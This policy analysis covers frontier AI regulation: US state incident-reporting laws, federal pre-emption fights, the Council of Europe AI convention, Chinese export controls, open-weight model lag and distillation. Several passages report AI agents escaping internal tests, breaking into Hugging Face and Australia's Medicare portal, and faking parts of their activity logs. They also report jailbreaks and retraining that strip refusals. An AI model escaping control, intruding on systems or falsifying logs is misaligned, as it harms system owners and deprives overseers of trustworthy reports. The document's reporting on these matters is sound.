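OpenAI probably owed none of the three states a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three laws define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury or damage that counts as a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic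 risk.

Arnold and Llerena applied this definition to the more serious break-in at Hugging Face and concluded that OpenAI arguably didn't have to report that either. An official of California's Office of Emergency Services agreed at the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold". Later that month, according to Mission Local, an outside investigation by METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That finding makes the deception part of the definition easier to meet. But someone would still have to show that catastrophic risk had materially increased, which is hard to judge without the information a report is supposed to provide.

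The European duty is also uncertain, because the Medicare agent was internal and the AI Act may not cover unreleased models. The deadlines differ by up to 12 days, but the larger problem is that the breach may not have triggered any of them.

None of these reports would have gone to Australia. The reporting section of SB 53, reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets California pass reports to its legislature, governor and agencies and to the federal government, but doesn't mention foreign governments. New York may share them with "other governmental entities", which could include foreign ones, but isn't required to. Neither state's reporting section requires the developer to warn the owner of the system its model entered. Australia is now considering a reporting duty of its own.

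### Copying more than diverging

Before New York's RAISE Act took effect, the legislature replaced much of it with wording from California's law. It also lowered the maximum fines, which were $10 million and $30 million in the original text, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that Illinois's law "largely tracks" the other two.

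New York then shortened the reporting deadline and introduced registration. Illinois kept both and added the audits. Its law also requires monthly updates to employees who report a concern internally, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Because no state requires what another forbids, a large developer can satisfy all three by meeting the strictest version of each duty, with one detailed framework, one yearly audit and a 72-hour reporting deadline. It still has to file with three offices.

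Moving out of these states would not exempt a developer from their laws. New York's law covers any model that operates even partly in the state, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that SB 53 is not expressly limited to developers based in California. To avoid the laws, a company would have to give up its customers in these states, and even that might not be enough under SB 53.

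Copying makes compliance cheaper, but it limits what states can learn from one another. Three states that define an incident the same way will miss the same events, and none of them can show whether a broader definition would work better. Other states can learn from Illinois's audits, which will show from 2028 whether auditors find problems that the companies did not disclose. Virginia has already ordered a study of independent verification, according to DLA Piper (2026).

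### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can pre-empt (displace) state laws by passing a statute. The president can't do so alone, and a federal agency can do so only within powers Congress has given it. In 2025, the Senate rejected a broad pre-emption proposal 99 to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026).

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how President Trump then turned to executive action. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that conflicting state laws are already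 pre-empted. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no such authority.

In the main lawsuits, xAI and the Justice Department challenged Colorado's AI Act of 2024. Colorado replaced the act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The suits may have contributed to that change, but they set no precedent against the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

The White House has also asked Congress to act. Its March 2026 framework would leave child protection, fraud and consumer law to the states, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026), states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption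 of state laws* (2026)).

Their bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws. On 19 November, however, Trahan proposed a federal minimum standard that would let more protective state laws stand. Democrats take control of the House in January. By the end of November, none of these efforts had produced a federal statute, and the three state laws remained on schedule.

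### One national rule or fifty experiments

Supporters of a national rule argue that companies need certainty. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, warned that 50 different state regimes could make the United States lose its lead in AI (AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026)). This is a fair complaint about state AI law as a whole, which also covers chatbots, hiring and deepfakes. It is weaker against three frontier laws that share most of their text, though it would be stronger if more states added their own audits or definitions.

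A better argument for federal law is that these risks are national. Arnold and Llerena note that states often lack the expertise, resources and political legitimacy to deal with national security threats. A report about a dangerous model may be of little use to a state office that can't investigate it. Some Democrats who want stricter rules also prefer federal ones. Ro Khanna, a California congressman who opposed SB 1047, wants a federal AI safety institute.

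State lawmakers answer that Congress has not acted. Several of them are Republicans, including Doug Fiefia of Utah, whose transparency bill died after the White House sent a one-line memo opposing it (NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026)). Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, would welcome strong federal legislation but wants states to keep their powers until it exists. Her position is hard to fault on frontier safety, because overriding the three laws without replacing them would leave American developers with little more than their own promises and the White House accord.

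A federal floor could meet both concerns. If Congress set a five-day reporting deadline as a floor, it would replace California's 15-day deadline but leave the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois in place. A federal ceiling would impose five days everywhere. But it isn't always obvious which law is more protective. Governments would learn more under a five-day deadline that covered breaches like the one at Medicare than under a 72-hour deadline that didn't cover them.

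## The Council of Europe convention: one treaty, two levels of duty

The lack of a federal AI law in the United States also shaped the first binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Because American negotiators had no statute from Congress to rely on, they would accept binding rules on governments' use of AI but not on private companies in general, according to Hoxtell (2025) in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*. The convention opened for signature in September 2024. Every party must apply it to public authorities but can choose a looser duty for companies.

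### What Article 3 requires

The Council of Europe (2024) adopted the convention in May 2024. Article 3 requires each party to apply it to AI activities of public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, a party must "address risks and impacts" in line with the convention's purpose. It must declare, when it signs or ratifies, whether it will do this by applying Chapters II to VI to them or by taking "other appropriate measures".

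Those five chapters contain most of the convention's substance. They require parties to protect human rights and democratic processes and to follow seven principles, including transparency, equality and privacy. Parties must also assess and reduce the risks of AI systems and provide remedies when the use of AI violates someone's rights.

Suppose a welfare office and a private bank use the same software, one to reject claims and the other to reject loan applications. If the software can significantly affect human rights, every party to the treaty must ensure that welfare applicants can get enough information to contest a decision and can complain to an authority. A party that applies the chapters to companies must ensure the same for the bank's customers. A party that takes other measures must still address the risk to those customers, but it might only encourage banks to adopt a code of conduct.

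The drafters' explanatory report, which Rotenberg (2025) reproduces in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, supports this reading, though it is not an authoritative interpretation. The duty concerning companies is binding, but the report explains that it does not necessarily require new legislation and that parties may use voluntary measures to meet it.

But the explanatory report also lets parties use existing laws and non-binding measures to carry out the rest of the convention. The choice in Article 3 therefore affects what a measure has to achieve more than what kind of measure a party takes. The chapters name specific results, such as a way to complain, whereas a party taking "other appropriate measures" largely decides for itself what is enough.

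### Three declarations

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie* records three declarations about companies:

- Norway will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors.
- The European Union will apply them through the AI Act to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. Other EU laws may also contribute.
- Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, which it does not specify.

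Norway's declaration is the simplest commitment, but Norway hasn't ratified the convention, so it isn't bound yet. Under its own declaration, the EU will meet its obligations through the AI Act, which it can amend. It has already amended the Act once to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, which are among the most relevant to individual rights.

The remaining signatories can wait until ratification to declare their choice, and a party can change its declaration at any time. The drafters expected parties that choose other measures to develop their approach as their regulation of companies evolves, but the text also allows a party to switch from applying the chapters to using other measures.

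The convention permits only one reservation, for federal states. Such a state must apply the convention to its central government, but it can limit its other obligations to fit the constitutional division of powers. In areas its constituent states control, it may then only have to inform them of the provisions, recommend the provisions and encourage action. If the United States ratified with this reservation, the convention could cover an AI system used by a federal agency but not the same system used by a state agency.

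### Exemptions and follow-up

National defence is outside the convention altogether. Parties also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. This exemption applies whether a public agency or a company carries out the work. Ordinary police work remains covered unless national security is at stake. If a system has both security and civilian uses, the convention covers the civilian ones.

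The research exemption covers AI systems that nobody has yet made available for use, unless they are tested in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This limit could matter for frontier models, whose developers have let agents escape during internal tests. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal apparently saw no patient records, but the potential to interfere with privacy might have been enough to rule out the exemption. Once a developer releases a system, the system's design and development should in principle comply with the convention too.

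Each party must set up an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. It must also report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can help settle disputes and recommend how to interpret the text, but it cannot impose penalties. Parties must try to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. Any party can leave with a little over three months' notice. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* quotes lawyers at Bird & Bird, who warn that the lack of strict enforcement criteria could limit the convention's impact. On Abbott and colleagues' scales, the convention combines a binding obligation with low precision and little delegation.

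Council of Europe members face some additional pressure. The European Court of Human Rights already hears complaints against them under the European Convention on Human Rights, and Hoxtell expects the AI convention to indirectly give the court a benchmark for applying existing rights to AI. The court cannot hear such complaints against the United States, Canada or Japan. Two parties could therefore make identical declarations but face different consequences for ignoring them.

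### How the choice entered the text

During the negotiations, the European Commission wanted the convention to cover companies by default and let governments opt out. The United States wanted it to exclude them unless a government opted in. Either version would have allowed the United States to exempt its companies, but opting out would have meant openly excusing them from a human rights treaty.

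Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the American position. *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, by the law firm Akin Gump, also lists Israel among the countries that threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies. The United States, Canada and Japan had no vote, but they had bargaining power because they could refuse to sign, which CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* notes would have reduced the treaty's reach.

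The EU could give way because its AI Act would regulate companies in Europe whatever the convention required. Many of its members, including Germany and France, also cared more about wide participation than about an ambitious text. The Commission still secured a duty for each party to declare how it will deal with companies. Companies had little reason to fight over the result, since US ones expected no new regulation from the treaty and European ones faced the AI Act anyway. Hoxtell found that their attendance at the plenary meetings dropped considerably after the negotiators released a draft in July 2023.

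The two sides reversed positions on national security. American officials wanted the convention to cover it, so that a country such as China could not join without accepting limits on its security agencies. The European Commission had no mandate to agree, because EU members control their own security, and the United States gave way. Each side thus weakened the treaty where its own legal powers were limited.

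Civil society groups attended the plenary meetings, but governments shut them out of the group that drafted the text. Before the last round of talks, they warned in a letter (published by ARTICLE 19 as *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*) that leaving companies out would give those companies "a blank check". PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, unanimously welcomed the finished draft but called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole", since private companies develop and deploy many AI systems. It urged member states to apply the whole convention to companies and hoped that reporting and peer pressure would strengthen the duties over time.

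Applying Chapters II to VI to companies is optional, but every party must apply the convention to its public authorities and address the risks from companies in some way. A government that did nothing about those risks would be in breach, although other parties could do little about it. In GZERO Media's *Europe adopts first “binding” treaty on AI*, the analyst Nick Reiners says the treaty is not especially binding because parties have to opt in, which goes further than the text justifies.

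Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiations, defended the flexible approach in an essay for Chatham House, arguing that countries can respond to AI together without responding identically, much as different uses of engines need different rules. GPPi (2026), the think tank where Hoxtell works, expects the flexible design to help the treaty last as technology changes. It points to the Council of Europe's earlier conventions on cybercrime and data protection, which also spread beyond Europe. The cybercrime convention had 76 parties by early 2025, according to Rotenberg, who helped draft the AI convention.

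### Whether the looser duty brought states in

In mid-October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories. Fifteen were Council of Europe members outside the EU, including the United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland. The others were the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, Uruguay and the EU, which signed for its 27 members. Only the EU has ratified. It did so on 15 May 2026 at a ministers' meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026), after the European Parliament approved the step by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). No other ratification appears to have followed by early December.

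The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification would count only towards the five. Even if enough signatories ratified before the end of December 2026, the convention would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

All five countries that had threatened to stay away signed, and the looser duty may well be why. But more than two years after the convention opened, none of them had become a party. The only signatory to ratify was the EU, which had wanted stricter rules for companies and would presumably have ratified a stricter text too, so the concession has not yet gained any ratifications. Barrett warned of treaties so weak that every country joins and little changes, but this convention's weaker text has not yet brought wide membership.

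The prospects for ratification differ among the five. Hoxtell considers US ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. Doughty Street Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention* says the UK government must lay the treaty before Parliament before ratifying it.

It is too early to call the trade a failure. The Council of Europe's data-protection convention opened in January 1981 and entered into force only in 1985. Switzerland decided in February 2025 to ratify the AI convention, and its Federal Office of Communications expects to consult on an implementing law in spring 2027. The Swiss plan combines legislation with industry standards and voluntary commitments, as the convention allows. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister particularly welcomed the freedom to adapt measures to national institutions, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша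 Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. Flexibility may therefore help some smaller countries join, though neither Switzerland nor North Macedonia had threatened to reject a stricter text.

The convention also gives states little reason to join quickly. Unlike Nordhaus's climate club, it imposes no penalty on outsiders, and it reserves few benefits for members. For example, countries that never signed can use the Council of Europe's voluntary method for assessing an AI system's effects on rights. Parties from outside the Council must also help pay for the Conference of the Parties. They do gain a say in its rules and decisions, which Hoxtell thinks could attract more countries once a few important ones have ratified.

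Countries that did not take part in the negotiations, such as China, can join only once the convention is in force and all existing parties have agreed to invite them.

A country that chooses the looser duty is usually not free-riding. If it fails to regulate a bank's lending software, the harm falls mostly on the bank's own customers, many of them in that country. The two levels of duty are therefore mainly a case of fragmentation. They can also allow free-riding, such as when a company's poorly controlled service helps someone flood another country's election with fake videos. The company's home country then avoids the cost of regulation while voters elsewhere bear the harm.

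### How far it reaches catastrophic risk

Free-riding is a greater concern with catastrophic risks, but the convention was not designed for them. It has no category for frontier models and no specific rules on AI-assisted weapons or loss of control. The explanatory report limits the convention's purpose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and says the convention is not meant to regulate all aspects of AI.

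Its general terms could still apply. A model that helped someone release an engineered pathogen would threaten the right to life, and Article 16 requires parties to have measures for identifying and preventing risks to human rights. Where appropriate, those measures must include testing before a system's first use. Parties must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses they judge incompatible with human rights. A government could base rules for frontier developers on these provisions, but one that preferred voluntary pledges could choose "other appropriate measures" for its companies and plausibly argue that the pledges were enough.

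The duty to exchange information may be more useful. Parties must share relevant information, "as appropriate", about AI's significant effects on human rights, including risks that arise in research or in private companies. The research exemption does not affect this duty. If the convention had been in force and both the United States and Australia had been parties, Australia could have cited it to ask for earlier notice of the Medicare breach, which none of the American state laws would have provided. However, the United States could have relied on the words "as appropriate" to refuse.

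The parties could add a separate agreement on frontier models, since the preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. Amending the convention would be harder, because every party would have to accept the change. Either option would bind only the states that joined. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, is unlikely to ratify even the existing convention soon, and China took no part in writing it.

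## Chinese developers and open-weight models

Chinese AI companies work under binding national rules, most of which control what a chatbot may tell the public. Until October 2026, Chinese developers' precautions against weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control depended mainly on voluntary promises.

### What binds a leading Chinese developer

| Rule | Legal force | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI services, August 2023 | Binding for services offered to the public in China | Content, personal data and copyright |
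| Labelling rules, September 2025 | Binding | Marks on AI-generated text, images, sound and video |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law, January 2026 | Binding, but addressed to the state | Research, ethics rules and risk monitoring |
| AI industry alliance's safety commitments, December 2024 | Voluntary | Safety teams, testing, data security and transparency |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Voluntary | Catastrophic risk |
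| Export controls on AI, October 2026 | Draft, but companies must already register exports | Cyberattack tools, self-replication and the most capable models |

Under the interim measures, a company whose service could sway public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the cyberspace regulator. The technical standard for the assessment lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". A service must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions. No American state examines chatbots in this way, but a model can pass the test and still be good at hacking. The measures also exempt companies that don't offer their AI to the public in China, and so do little to regulate models that people download abroad.

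Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed the industry alliance's commitments. They promised to test their models for dangers, but not to set danger thresholds or to stop if a model crossed one. Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI accepted those last two duties in Seoul, but none of them has published the promised framework. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, did not sign in Seoul, and no major Chinese developer has signed the EU's code.

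The export controls are the closest thing China has to a law on catastrophic risk. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Colville describes the thresholds in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. The draft would ban the export of AI that is very good at producing malicious code, escaping from test environments or copying itself. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of a model that has at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ operations to train (the same figure as California's) or ranks in the top ten of a leaderboard. Companies have had to register such exports since the day of the announcement. No earlier revision of the list did this, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

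China's planned AI export controls should prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). They would also give Beijing more control over a valuable industry, and they may be light. The draft exempts technology already in the public domain, and open-source releases could get automatic licences. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the procedures for open-sourcing and overseas use within a week, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). The draft also exempts foreign customers who use a model on the developer's own servers, where the developer can monitor them and cut them off.

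### Leakage through open weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and alter it. A developer that hosts its own model can screen requests, ban users, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options after an open release, as the UK's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A withdrawal order from the European Commission would not delete copies that people had already downloaded.

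A strict rule on one developer protects people against deliberate misuse only until someone releases an equally capable open model, so the rule's value depends on how long that takes. Suppose a law makes the leading developer block every request for help with a cyberattack, and an open model matches that developer's best model four months later. The law has then given defenders four months to repair their systems.

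*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, measures the lag in days. For each open model, it identifies the first day a public closed model reached the same score on a general index. Epoch AI, a research group, uses its own index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several Chinese models, including GLM-5.2 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

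| Source | Model | Ability | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | General | 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Raschka | Ergo (Amazon) | General | 177 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | General | About 6 months |
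| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |

The UK institute had measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so there is now less time to prepare. The gap may be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports an estimate of up to nine months, as Chinese laboratories lose access to rented chips and American companies make their models harder to copy. Raschka's figures don't show this growth yet. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. All these measures compare public models, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones they haven't released.

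General scores can also hide large differences in dangerous abilities. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best American models in tests of front-end coding, which builds the visible part of websites. A week later, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested the model on 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, whereas the best models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. But in one of ten attempts it completed the whole attack, which would take a skilled person about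 20 hours. The simulation had no active defenders.

Size limits who can use such a model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly three trillion parameters, which take up about three terabytes at one byte each. That is far more than a laptop can hold in memory, so an attacker would have to rent or own a cluster of AI chips. But smaller or more efficient models are cheap to run. The UK institute estimates that one long attempt at a simulated attack costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5.

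Western companies release open weights too. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026, and PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* describes recent releases by two other American firms. By Raschka's figures, losing every Chinese open model would set attackers back only about three months, because they could switch to the best remaining one. A ban would also lose some benefits of open models. Hospitals and banks can run them without sending data to the developer, and some safety research requires access to the weights.

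Even where American state laws apply to a Chinese developer, low revenue may exempt it from their heavier duties. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $105 million, according to CAISI, far below the $500 million threshold.

### Whether Chinese models are less safe

The widest published gap appears in September 2025 results from NIST (2025), CAISI's parent agency. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. GLM-5.2 did better in 2026, refusing most openly malicious cyber requests even with a public jailbreak. But it never refused any of ten tasks that asked for a working exploit without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than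 other Chinese ones.

These tests partly compare closed models with open ones rather than American with Chinese. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters in place, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without such filters. A Western company's open model would also lose its filters if run this way. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent less than $200 retraining Meta's Llama 2 until the largest version refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests. Better refusals protect ordinary users and stop casual misuse, but they don't stop anyone willing to alter the weights.

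Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model is harder to undo, and Chinese developers have begun to try it. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. The model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's own cyber test, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained with the data, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The reduction is modest, and the model still beat its predecessor. Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would extend the "absolute frontier" of cyber capability. This limit resembles OpenAI's clause about careless rivals, because it rises whenever another company builds a more dangerous model.

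### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many difficult questions, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, NDTV's publication of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes one Chinese project that did this. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them to make 10,750 bilingual examples, and used these to train an Alibaba model further.

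Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, or distil others' models with permission. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes this from distillation without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. According to Just Security, Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

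The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory on 8 September 2026 against six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies accuse Z.ai, for example, of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not allege that Beijing directed them.

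A Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory an attack on China's AI development. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce had already rejected similar charges as baseless and said that many American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). At talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. According to an American official, they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

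The Chinese reply is right about the technique but doesn't address the complaint about fake accounts. How much distillation has narrowed the gap is harder to settle. The same American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If the gap widens now that American companies have strengthened their defences, that will be only weak evidence for Washington's view, because Chinese developers are also losing access to chips.

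### Two kinds of free-riding

A company that distils a rival's model without permission free-rides on capability research that the rival paid for, and the direct loss is commercial. Free-riding on safety effort is a separate matter, because a company could test a copied model more thoroughly than the original developer did, or develop its own model without testing it at all.

Distillation can undermine safety by transferring a model's abilities without its safeguards, and by shortening the lead that a careful developer might otherwise use to take precautions. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made a version of the first point in April, but the guardrails he mentioned keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Those guardrails have little to do with catastrophic risk.

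The evidence that Chinese developers free-ride on safety is therefore separate from the evidence about distillation: it is their missing Seoul frameworks, their models' weak refusals and their open release of models with few working safeguards. However, Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before releasing the model's weights in August.

### "If we slow down, China will not"

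Dario Amodei of Anthropic writes that American companies can slow down by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, but if they slow down more than that, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, replies that nobody in Washington can tell her how large a lead would be enough. She thinks the worry about China is more psychological than technical, and that people cite the country's engineers, electricity and data as advantages even though its developers still lack advanced chips.

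Even on the smallest estimate of the lag, American developers could pause briefly and stay ahead. If they all stopped for six weeks and the Chinese developers kept their pace, Kimi's lag would fall from 93 days to about 51. A year-long pause would eliminate the lag.

The argument also fits badly with Washington's view of distillation. A student model learns from answers that a stronger model has already given, so copying is much more useful for catching up than for overtaking. The researchers who distilled o1 warned that heavy reliance on the method could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. If distillation is the main reason for China's progress, a slower American frontier would slow Chinese developers too. The fear of being overtaken is better founded if the Chinese account is correct and the progress is mostly their own.

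China's actions since October suggest some concern about AI risk. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced its Hy4 model's cyber functions before release and that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship model without releasing the weights. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become able to cause real harm. In November, the state planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for developers. Commercial motives may also have played a part, since a company that withholds weights can charge for access.

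The export draft restricts what leaves China but does not limit what a company may train or use at home, and Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. So far, China's government and developers have shown that they will restrict some dangerous abilities, at least in what they release abroad. Neither they nor the US government have offered to limit the pace of development.

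## Proposals to bind the leading AI states and deal with those outside

Other governments have pressed for international control of the most advanced models. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal as world leaders gathered at the United Nations.

### The September call

The appeal, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

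- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI models cross certain thresholds of capability.

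The call directs its demand for mandatory testing at companies, which can't make testing compulsory for their rivals. Governments could, but the second demand asks them only for common standards. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

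Twenty-two leaders endorsed the call at its launch, representing the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them, so almost all the developers that the first demand addresses are based in countries whose leaders did not endorse the call.

France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a meeting on frontier AI on 23 September and launched a follow-up in Paris on 9 November, so its absence didn't mean opposition. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Prime Minister of Canada published, cites the September call. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers did not sign.

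The Paris signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, but those standards depend on the country, and the United States has no federal frontier safety law. The signatories also don't seem to have settled how much checking they want. The Canadian version lists the urgent priorities as transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the French text in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds verification.

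The German civil rights group AlgorithmWatch thinks such diplomacy wastes time. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He would rather see the EU and the United States enforce existing AI and computer-crime laws, with prison for executives or fines in the billions. Enforcement could deter another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, and governments could pursue it while they negotiate. But European and American prosecutors have little power over a developer that works entirely in China.

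### Trump's refusal and China's position

President Trump responded to the call the next day, telling the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he objected on economic grounds, saying he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution, and that he wants the Department of Justice to watch the technology instead. He also wants to stay ahead of China. The day before the speech, he had written "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", as quoted in Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*.

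Trump also distrusts the people giving the warnings, whom he equated with those who warn about climate change. That description does not fit Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk well. They run three of the leading AI companies, and all three had called for slower development that month (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). On 23 September, the heads of AI companies asked the UN for regulation, and Amodei said that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity (AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026)). A sceptic could reply that established companies sometimes welcome rules that hold back newcomers.

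The race with China is Trump's most serious reason for not slowing AI development, but it is mainly a reason not to slow down alone. If both countries stopped for six months, the American lead would be the same afterwards. Under a permanent ceiling on capability, Chinese developers could keep working until they reached it, which would end the American lead. An American government that cares about its lead therefore has reason to prefer a joint pause to a joint ceiling.

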